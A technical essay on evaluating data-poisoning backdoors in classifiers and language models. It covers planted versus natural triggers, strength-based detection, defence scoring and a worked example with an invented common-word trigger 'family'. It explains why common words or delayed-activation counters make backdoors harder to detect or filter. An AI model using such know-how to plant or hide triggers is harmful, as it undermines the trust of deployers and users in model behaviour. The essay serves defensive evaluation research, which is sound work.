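*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature without making assumptions about the data. Many defences borrow an idea from robust statistics and treat poisoned examples as outliers. That approach relies on knowing roughly how clean data should be distributed, and nobody knows this for photographs.

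Their two main examples use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some cat pictures without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. In the second, they left the training data unchanged, but adding a small tennis ball to a picture could still make a model answer "tennis ball", which would count as a backdoor attack under most definitions.

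These examples are not a theorem, but their core argument can be made exact. Suppose the same training set could have come from an attacker who pasted hats onto cats or from a photographer whose cats really wore hats. A detector that uses only the training set must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

The argument covers only data that both histories could have produced. A detector can still find "cf" by assuming that honest reviewers don't write it, which will usually be right. Triggers can also be discovered from labelled inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, an observer with enough of them can reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs set off a backdoor. The observer might then learn that hats matter, but not who put them in the photographs. Outside evidence, such as the original photographs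 or a record of who contributed each one, can settle that question.

### The strongest feature

Every defence has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to flag the weaker one first.

They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that gives 1 for inputs with some property and 0 for the rest. Its support in a training set $S$ is the set of examples that have the property:

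$$\Phi(S)=\{(x,y)\in S : \phi(x)=1\}.$$

For a trigger word, the support is every training example that contains the word, clean or poisoned.

To see how much these examples matter, they train many models on random subsets $S'$ of the training set. Let $f(z;S')$ be the margin on an example $z$, meaning the trained model's score for the label given to $z$ minus its highest score for any other label. The output function is the average margin on examples with the feature, when exactly $k$ other examples with the feature were in the training subset:

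$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[f(z;S')\;\big|\;\#\Phi(S')=k,\ z\notin S'\big]\Big].$$

The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

A few extra pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's results on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Extra pictures with grass in them change little.

To illustrate this, they put a red square on a random 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and gave all of those images the same label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. For a given image and each value of $k$, they averaged the image's margin over the models whose training half contained exactly $k$ marked images but not the image itself. The margin on marked images rose steadily with $k$, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

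CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 500 had the square, and about 95% of random halves contain between 228 and 272 of them. This experiment therefore measures the backdoor's strength only near $k=250$ and gives little information about the effect of the first few poisoned images.

The formal assumption also requires the trigger to be stronger than other features of equal support at only one value of $k$, the one that a typical random subset contains. The justification is that an effective backdoor has a low $g(0)$ and a high $g(p)$, where $p$ is the size of the support, so the curve must rise steeply somewhere. However, the steep rise may occur at a different value of $k$.

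One of their own tests shows the difference. They ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones, using the AUROC. This is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was at least 97% for seven attacks but 60.9% for the eighth, which had a poisoning rate of 5%. A random half of that training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the models to learn the trigger so well that one more changed nothing, so the trigger's strength was about zero. With smaller subsets, containing about 750 poisoned images each, the AUROC rose to 99.34%.

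### Where a common word breaks the assumption

A common word can fail this test even when the model hasn't fully learned the backdoor. In the earlier example, "film" occurs in 4,000 clean reviews and an attacker adds 100 poisoned ones. Both $k$ and the average in $g$ include all 4,100 reviews, so the clean ones dilute the poison's effect twice.

Suppose each extra poisoned review raises the margin on the other poisoned reviews by $c$, and the clean reviews have no effect and feel none. With $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned reviews in the support, an extra review is poisoned only $m/(n+m)$ of the time, and only that same share of the reviews in the average benefits. The strength is therefore

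$$s=c\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2.$$

For a word that never occurs in clean reviews, this is $c$. For a word that occurs in 100 clean reviews it is a quarter of $c$, and for "film" it is $c/1681$. The true figure for "film" would probably be even lower, because clean negative reviews containing the word counteract the poison.

A word like "superb" gains strength from clean examples. If it is the strongest feature in the data, a defence that treats the strongest feature as the trigger will flag enthusiastic reviews and leave the poisoned ones in place.

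The assumption fails for the word "film" itself but could still hold for the misplaced word, because the definition lets a feature be any property of the input. The property "contains 'film' in a place where it doesn't fit" may have a support of only the 100 poisoned reviews, and hence a strength of $c$. The earlier results for "director" suggest that models may learn properties like this. The assumption wouldn't hold in this way if the poisoned reviews used "film" naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues used small artificial patterns in their eight attacks, so how well their method handles common features remains an open question.

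### Backdoors that nobody planted

Other clean models also have triggers like the tennis ball. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 models trained in the ordinary way, most of them image classifiers. They searched each model for triggers similar in form to those used in 20 known types of backdoor attack. They found 315 of these "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

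Some of these triggers were as effective as planted ones. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet model give the target label to 93.82% of 50,000 validation images. Inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped a film-review classifier's label for 90% of the reviews in two test sets.

However, these results are for triggers found by searching. A search over thousands of words or millions of possible patches returns the most effective trigger it can find, so that trigger's ASR doesn't predict the ASR of a typical word. When Raghuram and colleagues chose the word "seriously" as their trigger in advance, their unpoisoned model had an ASR of only 6.58%. Natural backdoors are therefore a reason to measure the reference ASR for the chosen trigger, rather than assume it must be high.

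The ASRs of natural backdoors also vary greatly by task. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched six code models for natural backdoors, using variable and function names as triggers. They counted a success only if the model gave a different output without the trigger, which rules out ordinary mistakes. ASRs ranged from 2.84% to 73.82% for detecting security flaws and from about 1% to 22% for describing code in words, and stayed below 10% for repairing code. Planted triggers reached nearly 100% on the flaw-detection task.

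Some of the triggers are names few people would type, such as "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", but others are everyday names. In a search for code that reads credentials from a file, changing the name "path" to "filename" moved an insecure snippet from sixth place to second. The name "filename" appears in 3.66% of the Python training examples, so programmers could easily cause this effect by accident.

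Chen and colleagues also looked for a difference between planted and natural triggers inside the CodeBERT model. In the deeper layers, inputs with a planted trigger formed a separate cluster, while inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed with the rest. This is only weak evidence that a trigger's origin affects how the model represents it, because the planted triggers were also much more effective, and one of them, "testo_init", is an odd name. Either difference could produce the clusters. A fair test would plant an ordinary name and compare it with a natural trigger of equal ASR.

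Ordinary objects can also serve as planted triggers. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) selected objects already present in a public image collection and trained backdoored models with them as triggers. The models responded reliably to the objects and lost little clean accuracy. An auditor therefore can't tell whether someone planted a trigger just from knowing that it is an everyday object.

### An attempt to separate the two

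In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to separate planted triggers from natural ones using a small set of clean examples and access to the model's internals. They reasoned that a natural trigger uses the same features that distinguish the two classes. For example, a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak made one clean model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

The method starts with a trigger, found by another scanner, that makes the model mistake class A for class B. It looks for the smallest set of internal units for which swapping values between pictures of A and B makes the model swap their labels. It then does the same for pictures of A with and without the trigger. If the two sets of units largely overlap, the method classifies the trigger as natural.

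The new method was tested in TrojAI, a US government competition in which teams must identify which models contain backdoors. In one round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. A leading scanner wrongly flagged more than 400 of those clean models when it was allowed to look for large triggers. Over several rounds, adding the new method removed between 78% and 100% of that scanner's false alarms, but it also missed up to 30% more of the models with planted backdoors.

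The method still works only if a planted trigger does not resemble the difference between the classes. The trigger "superb" does not meet this condition. If an attacker poisoned a review dataset so that "superb" had twice its usual effect, the trigger would still consist of features that separate positive reviews from negative ones, and the method would probably classify it as natural. The indistinguishability argument matters most in this case.

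### Two definitions of a backdoor

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "backdoor" means. Under a behavioural definition, a model has a backdoor if some trigger reliably produces the target output, regardless of how the model learned that response. Tao and colleagues use this definition and set four conditions. The model must be accurate on clean inputs, the trigger must produce the target label, the same trigger must work on most of the inputs it is aimed at, and a person must still give those inputs their original label after the trigger is added.

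A backdoor, defined by its cause, is a change in behaviour that the poison introduced. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) takes this approach, comparing a backdoored model with a benign one. The two models also give different outputs on some inputs without the trigger. The report calls these "side-effect inputs", and ASR alone would miss them.

The table applies both definitions to cases from earlier in this text and to one invented trigger.

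| Trigger | Backdoor by behaviour | Backdoor by cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word on SST-2, ASR 100%, reference ASR 8.92% | Yes | Yes, 91.08 points |
| Poetry style on SST-2, ASR 93.35%, reference ASR 79.45% | Yes, where the rewriting kept the true label | Weak, 13.90 points |
| "tomatoes" in a clean review model, 90% of labels flipped | Yes | No |
| Invented trigger, ASR 30%, reference ASR 5% | Not by the usual standard | Yes, 25 points |

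The last row depends on what counts as "reliably", and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) questions whether a harmful backdoor must have a high ASR.

The behavioural definition needs only one model. An evaluator measures the model's clean accuracy and ASR, and has people check that the trigger leaves the true labels unchanged. If a search produced the trigger, the evaluator must measure ASR on inputs that the search didn't use.

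Applying the causal definition also requires a reference model, its ASR on the same triggered inputs, and enough training runs of both models to rule out chance. Measures of a model's internals can seldom replace these. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares many measures of the traces that backdoors leave in inputs, weights and activations. Most of them require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned examples, which someone auditing a downloaded model won't have.

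A poisoned model can have more backdoors by behaviour than its attacker planted. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) showed that people who knew neither the trigger nor the training data could construct several other effective triggers for poisoned image classifiers. Whether these are also backdoors by cause depends on whether they work on a reference model, so each trigger's ASR must be measured on that model too.

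The right definition depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to deploy a review classifier should care that "tomatoes" breaks it, because an attacker can exploit that weakness wherever it came from. A researcher who claims that a poisoning attack works, or a customer who accuses a supplier of sabotage, needs the causal definition. The cause also matters for repairs. Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to remove than natural backdoors, which can reflect a real similarity between classes.

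### Scoring a defence

A defence against poisoning should undo what the poison did, so the reference ASR is the right target for the ASR after the defence, as the clean-label floor already showed for images. With $\text{ASR}_p$ and $\text{ASR}_0$ as before, and $\text{ASR}_d$ for the poisoned model's ASR after the defence, the share of the poison's effect that the defence removed is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_p-\text{ASR}_d}{\text{ASR}_p-\text{ASR}_0}.$$

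If these rates are 85%, 12% and 9%, the defence removed 73 of the 76 points above the 9% baseline, or 96%. Measured against a baseline of zero, it would appear to have removed only 86%.

An ASR far below the reference after a defence can be a sign that the defence has damaged what the model learned from clean data. Suppose "superb" has a reference ASR of 40%, poisoning raises it to 90%, and a defence lowers it to 5%. The defence has undone the poisoning, but it has probably also taught the model to ignore a word that helps predict the sentiment of real reviews. The evaluator should check this by measuring accuracy on clean reviews that contain "superb" before and after the defence, because the loss might not show in overall accuracy.

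The defence may also change the model's ordinary mistakes, for instance by leaving it with less training data. A useful second reference is therefore the ASR of a model trained after applying the same defence to the clean training set. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar test, but for accuracy. Its filter removed few examples from clean data and caused no significant loss, whereas two older filters removed so many that performance fell considerably.

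A filter removes much more clean data when the trigger is a common word. In the "film" example, deleting every review that contains the word would remove all 100 poisoned reviews and 4,000 clean ones, together 41% of the training set. Even with artificial triggers, a filter can remove mostly clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of images in most of their tests, so when only 1.5% of the images were poisoned, at least 85% of those removed were clean. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points across the eight attacks, a modest loss given that filtering restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 83%.

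*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting three results together: whether the attack still works, the accuracy of the retrained model, and how much data the defence discarded. In its backdoor tests, one competing defence had a much lower attack success rate than the others, but only because it discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%.

Their own method uses outside evidence, which the indistinguishability argument does not rule out. An investigator first verifies a small number of training examples as clean or poisoned, and the method then flags others that resemble the poisoned ones. Against attacks on single CIFAR-10 images, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples while discarding under 2% of the data. If the trigger were a common word such as "film", an investigator would have to decide whether a particular use of it came from an attacker or an honest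 reviewer, which may be impossible from the text alone.

A common trigger word can also undermine a repair that deletes no data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a defence that finds the trigger, then trains a copy of the model to match the original's answers on 512 clean prompts. This lowered the average ASR from 95% to 1% across the paper's main tests, but it works only if the clean prompts don't activate the original's backdoor. One of the triggers in a separate detection test was "given", which appears in 23% of clean instructions. At that rate, about 118 of the 512 prompts would contain it, and the copy could learn the backdoor behaviour from the original's answers. A defender could drop those prompts, but the repaired model would then get no training on natural uses of "given".

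### Testing the detectors

A detector can miss a backdoored model or flag a clean one, and published tests often measure these two error rates under favourable conditions. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) first tested three detectors on 140 review classifiers from TrojAI, half of them with backdoors. The detectors correctly classified 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

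They then trained their own backdoored models and varied the training settings. Two changes to the usual settings each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. The results also varied widely between datasets and types of trigger, which a single average over a benchmark would hide. These harder tests measured only the share of backdoored models each detector caught, so a detector that flagged every model would have scored 100%.

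Khilar later found a similar weakness with clean models. The false-positive rate of a detector based on model weights had been measured only on models trained with one recipe. When Khilar trained clean models at different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, the detector wrongly flagged two of six. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none. With only six models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

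Neither test used a common word as the trigger. Yan and colleagues used a rare word, a fixed sentence and an infrequent sentence structure. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that its detector caught ordinary trigger words, including "please" and "given". But the detector scores a word partly by how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts it. In the main tests of the same type of attack, the trigger was at the front of the prompt, where "given" would usually look out of place. A natural "given" in the middle of a sentence would get a lower score, so catching the inserted word is weak evidence that the detector would catch the same word when a user writes it naturally.

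The missing control is a set of models that learned to respond to the word from clean data. For "superb", these would be models trained on honest reviews in which the word nearly always comes with a positive label. A detector provides evidence of poisoning only if it separates these models from ones in which poison has strengthened the link between word and label, because a detector that flags both groups has just found a strong feature.

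## A complete evaluation of a common-word trigger, worked through

The numbers in this case are invented, except where a sentence names a source. An attacker has poisoned the training data of a film-review classifier to make it label any review containing the word "family" as positive. The evaluator has 10,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The word already occurs in 500 negative reviews and 500 positive ones, so its trigger prevalence is 10%.

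The evaluator trains five models on the poisoned data and five reference models on the same data without the poison. Each result for "the poisoned model" or "the reference model" is an average over its five runs.

### Clean accuracy, group by group

The evaluator starts by running both models on the test reviews with nothing added.

| Natural test reviews | Number | Reference model correct | Poisoned model correct |
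|---|---|---|---|
| With "family", negative | 500 | 460 (92%) | 300 (60%) |
| With "family", positive | 500 | 460 (92%) | 485 (97%) |
| Without "family", negative | 4,500 | 4,140 (92%) | 4,140 (92%) |
| Without "family", positive | 4,500 | 4,140 (92%) | 4,140 (92%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 (92.00%) | 9,065 (90.65%) |

The poisoned model's clean accuracy (CA) is the average over these groups, weighted by size:

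$$0.90\times 92\% + 0.05\times 60\% + 0.05\times 97\% = 90.65\%.$$

The poisoned model gets 160 more negative reviews wrong and 25 more positive reviews right, a net loss of 135 correct labels that lowers overall accuracy by 1.35 points. Accuracy on the 9,000 reviews without the word is unchanged, so there is no sign of general damage.

A developer could easily overlook this loss. Someone who has only the poisoned model sees an accuracy of 90.65% and has nothing to compare it with. Even a developer who expects 92% might not worry, because the 1.35-point gap is within the 95% margin of error, which is about 1.8 points on a test set of 1,000 reviews.

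The size of the loss also shows that the backdoor often fails on natural uses of the word. By the earlier formula, a perfect backdoor would have caused a 4.2-point loss. This one added a net 160 errors among the 460 negative reviews that the reference model got right, or about 35%.

The 60% accuracy on negative reviews containing the word has a margin of error of about 4 points. A test set of only 1,000 reviews would include about 50 such reviews, and the margin would be about 14 points.

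### Inserting the word

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the evaluator inserts "family" at a random point in each of the 4,500 negative reviews that lack the word. Leaving out the 500 that already contain it keeps the attacker's reviews separate from those of ordinary users. The evaluator also runs the model on the same 4,500 reviews unchanged, and again with "music" inserted at the same points. "Music" is the placebo, a noun about as common as "family" in the clean training data and just as evenly split between the labels.

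| Word inserted | Reference model says "positive" | Poisoned model says "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 (8%) | 360 (8%) |
| "music" (placebo) | 405 (9%) | 405 (9%) |
| "family" (trigger) | 540 (12%) | 2,025 (45%) |

The ASR is 45% and the reference ASR is 12%, so the poison added 33 points. That is 37.5% of the maximum 88 points it could have added.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced the ASR difference in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. As a rule of thumb, they call an attack's strength significantly overestimated if the reference ASR is more than a quarter of the poisoned model's ASR. Here the ratio is 12/45, or about 27%, which is slightly above their threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, and reporting both rates is more informative than reporting only whether a trigger exceeds it.

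The reference model's 12% consists of its ordinary 8% error rate on these reviews, 1 point from inserting an unrelated word, and 3 more from using "family", perhaps because the word has pleasant associations. With the placebo, "music", both models give 9%, so the poisoned model's extra 33 points are specific to "family", at least compared with this one placebo. Hu and colleagues ran a similar control for their rare string, putting a neutral identifier in the same block of context, and the attacker's command almost never appeared.

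The evaluator makes two more checks before attributing the 33 points to the backdoor. First, people read 200 of the altered reviews and find that all are still negative. By the rule of $3/n$, inserting the word probably changes the true label of fewer than 1.5% of reviews, far too few to explain the gain. Second, the ASR's standard deviation across training runs is 6 points for the poisoned models and 2 for the reference models. With five runs of each, the standard error of the gain is about 2.8 points, so chance differences between runs are very unlikely to explain it.

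### Natural uses of the word

In 500 negative reviews, the word "family" occurs naturally because the reviewer mentions a family in the film or watching it with their own. The reference model misclassifies 8% of these reviews, and the poisoned model misclassifies 40%. That is 160 extra errors in 10,000 reviews, even though no attacker inserted the word.

The poison adds 33 points on inserted words and 32 on natural ones, a difference well within the sampling error. The evaluator could not have assumed the two results would match, since a backdoor may respond mainly to a word that doesn't fit its sentence. If the natural rate had stayed at 8%, the backdoor would have harmed almost no ordinary users, even with the same ASR of 45%.

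Adding "family" to a review causes 0.33 extra errors on average, so the attacker would have to alter about 485 reviews to cause as many errors as ordinary reviewers cause in 10,000 reviews.

If the word appeared in 2% of reviews instead of 10%, still evenly split, there would be 32 extra errors and CA would fall by only 0.27 points. A negative review containing "family" would still have a 40% chance of getting the wrong label. A company whose customers write differently from the test reviewers should therefore combine the 40% with its own word counts.

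### The standard report and the full one

Common definitions of clean accuracy and attack success rate require only the first column of results below. Neither *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, nor Zeng and colleagues include a reference model in their definitions.

| Measurement | Standard report | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.65% | 90.65%, reference 92.00% |
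| Accuracy on negative reviews with the word | Not reported | 60%, reference 92% |
| Accuracy on positive reviews with the word | Not reported | 97%, reference 92% |
| Accuracy on reviews without the word | Not reported | 92%, reference 92% |
| ASR | 45% | 45%, reference 12% |
| Gain from the poison | Not reported | 33 points, 37.5% of the possible gain |
| Placebo word | Not reported | 9%, reference 9% |
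| Extra errors on natural negative reviews with the word | Not reported | 160 in 10,000 test reviews |

The attack is somewhat weaker than its ASR suggests, because 12 of the 45 points would be there without any poison. The model also misclassifies two in five negative reviews that mention a family, so it harms ordinary users much more than the CA suggests. Someone who saw only the standard report would probably conclude that this is a mediocre attack on a model that otherwise works well.

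If the evaluator pooled the inserted and natural reviews, counting every negative review that contains "family", the ASR would be (2,025 + 200)/5,000, or 44.5%. That is almost the same as before, and it doesn't show that 200 of the errors were on reviews nobody had altered.

The poisoning planted a real backdoor that gives an attacker slightly less than a 50% chance of success on each review. The backdoor appears to be specific to this word, though only one placebo was tested, and it is poorly hidden from users. A company shouldn't deploy this model, and a researcher shouldn't call the attack stealthy just because accuracy dropped by only 1.35 points.

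The verdict applies only to the amount of poison used, since more might push the ASR well above 45%.

### The same classifier with a rare string

Now suppose the attacker uses a meaningless string that appears in none of the 10,000 test reviews. The poisoned model has a CA of 92%, the same as the reference model. Inserting the string into all 5,000 negative reviews gives an ASR of 98%, against a reference ASR of 8%, so the poison has added 90 of a possible 92 points. These figures are realistic, since Shen and colleagues measured a reference ASR of 8.24% and a poisoned ASR of 100% for a rare word on a set of offensive posts.

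| | Common word | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.65% | 92% |
| ASR | 45% | 98% |
| Reference ASR | 12% | 8% |
| Gain from the poison | 33 points | 90 points |
| Share of possible gain | 37.5% | 97.8% |
| Extra errors on natural reviews with the trigger | 160 | 0 |

For the rare string, the standard report is nearly accurate. ASR overstates the poison's contribution by only 8 points, and the test set used to compute CA contains no reviews with the trigger.

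The rare string looks far more dangerous on these numbers, but they don't measure whether a triggered review would reach the model. Chen and colleagues recommend a trigger that overlaps as little as possible with clean data, to protect accuracy, but also advise against low-frequency words, which people notice more easily. Neither trigger meets both recommendations, because the common word overlaps too much with clean data and the rare string is too conspicuous.

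Nguyen and colleagues provide a simple way to include screening. If a system checks inputs before the model sees them, and the evaluator counts every rejected input as a failed attack, then

$$\text{ASR}=q\times r,$$

where $q$ is the share of triggered inputs that pass the check and $r$ is the success rate among those that pass. In one of their tests, an older attack's ASR fell from 94.26% to 20.14% when both the poisoned training molecules and the triggered test molecules had to pass a chemistry check.

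Suppose a filter for odd text lets through 10% of the reviews with the rare string and 80% of those with "family" inserted at random. If the success rate among the reviews that pass is unchanged, ASR falls to 9.8% for the string and 36% for the common word, so the common word becomes the more successful trigger. An attacker who works "family" into a sensible sentence would probably get nearly every review through the filter. The 40% rate on natural reviews would then be a better forecast of the attacker's success than the ASR of 45%.

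### What a rare trigger makes unnecessary

If a trigger never occurs in clean data, the evaluator can skip splitting clean accuracy by whether the trigger is present, testing on natural uses and estimating accidental activations, because there is nothing to measure. There is also little need to have people relabel the altered reviews, since a meaningless string seldom changes what a review says.

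The reference model is also less important here, because the poisoned model's error rate on the same reviews without the string is 8%, the same as the reference ASR. Using that error rate instead is reasonable when the trigger is a meaningless string and the classifier's clean accuracy hasn't changed. For "family", it would give 8% instead of 12%.

The evaluator still has to count the trigger in clean data to justify dropping these tests, and check whether the backdoor fires without the trigger. *BadMoE* (2025) does both for optimised triggers in language models. It searched 2,464 ordinary inputs for exact matches, matches after standardising the characters, and matching token sequences, and found no triggers. On these inputs, two backdoored models never produced the attacker's output, an insult, and a third produced it for one input. The models without a backdoor never produced it.

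These are good results, though a true activation rate of about one in 820 could still produce no activations in 2,464 inputs. The evaluator should also try similar strings and common typing errors, which can set off even a rare-string backdoor.

### Evaluating a model without access to its training

Many evaluators can only run a finished model. If they have a particular word in mind, they can still make most of the measurements in the "family" case, but not those that need the reference model.

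Evaluators can split clean accuracy by label and by whether the review contains "family". The poisoned model correctly classifies 60% of negative reviews with the word, 97% of positive reviews with it and 92% of reviews without it. This pattern suggests that the word pushes the model towards "positive".

To confirm that "family" causes the errors, the evaluator can replace it with another word in the 500 natural negative reviews, as in the "director" example. If the error rate fell from 40% to 10%, "family" would account for 30 of the 40 percentage points. This test doesn't need a reference model because each review is its own control.

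Matched pairs also work for inserted words. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor confined to the part of a language model that looks up stored values. In a small model, they compared pairs of inputs that differed only in the trigger, excluding inputs whose correct answer was the target. The model gave the target output for 96.6% of the inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of the same inputs without it. The trigger's tokens never occurred in the ordinary data, so it had no ordinary meaning that could explain the gap.

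The ordinary meaning of "family" also affects the model's output, and the matched pairs can't remove that effect. In the invented case, inserting the word raises the poisoned model's rate from 8% to 45%, a gain of 37 points. Subtracting the placebo's 9% instead of the 8% gives 36 points. Both figures overstate the backdoor's true contribution of 33 points, because part of the rise would also occur in an unpoisoned model.

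| Estimate of the poison's effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, poisoned model only | 45 − 8 | 37 points |
| Trigger against placebo, poisoned model only | 45 − 9 | 36 points |
| Trigger in both models | 45 − 12 | 33 points |

Other review classifiers can serve as a rough substitute for the reference model. If five classifiers from unrelated developers label 10% to 15% of the reviews with "family" inserted as positive, a rate of 45% for the tested model is clearly unusual. This doesn't prove the model was poisoned, because it could have learned the same association from clean data.

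An outside evaluator can also measure trigger prevalence by counting the word in reviews from the intended users, or in public text, as *The Model Plants the Trigger* does with chatbot conversations. The evaluator can use the perplexity filter from Yang and colleagues to check how much an inserted word stands out. The filter doesn't need tuning on training data, which many users can't obtain.

None of these tests would expose a backdoor with delayed activation. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* that a delay would make everyday words practical as triggers. Their backdoor counts uses of the trigger and keeps the model's behaviour normal until the count reaches a threshold. Their experiments demonstrated the delay with rare words but did not test how well it would work with a common one.

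One of their examples has a threshold of 10,000 uses. The evaluation of "family" would give each model only 5,500 reviews containing the word, 1,000 natural and 4,500 altered, so a backdoor with that threshold would pass every test here. An evaluator with the model file should check it for anything that stores a count between inputs, which an ordinary classifier does not need.

### What to report

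For a common-word trigger, a report should include the following quantities, with the number of inputs behind each rate.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger prevalence, by true label | How many ordinary inputs already contain the trigger? | Assuming that the clean test set is free of triggers |
| Clean accuracy of both models | Did the poison change overall performance? | Judging the poisoned model's accuracy with nothing to compare it with |
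| Accuracy with and without the trigger, by true label | Which inputs does the model get wrong? | Missing a large loss in a small group |
| ASR on inserted triggers | How often does an attacker who adds the trigger succeed? | Taking good clean accuracy as a sign of safety |
| Reference ASR, with the gain in points and as a share of the possible gain | How much did the poison add? | Crediting the poison with ordinary errors or the word's own meaning |
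| Placebo rate in both models | Does the backdoor respond to this word or to any inserted word? | Mistaking a reaction to odd text for a precise trigger |
| Target rate in both models on natural non-target inputs with the trigger | How often do ordinary users set off the backdoor? | Assuming that natural and inserted words have the same effect |
| Results of every training run, with the number of poisoned examples | How repeatable is the result, and at what level of poison? | Relying on a lucky run, or calling a model robust after a weak attack |
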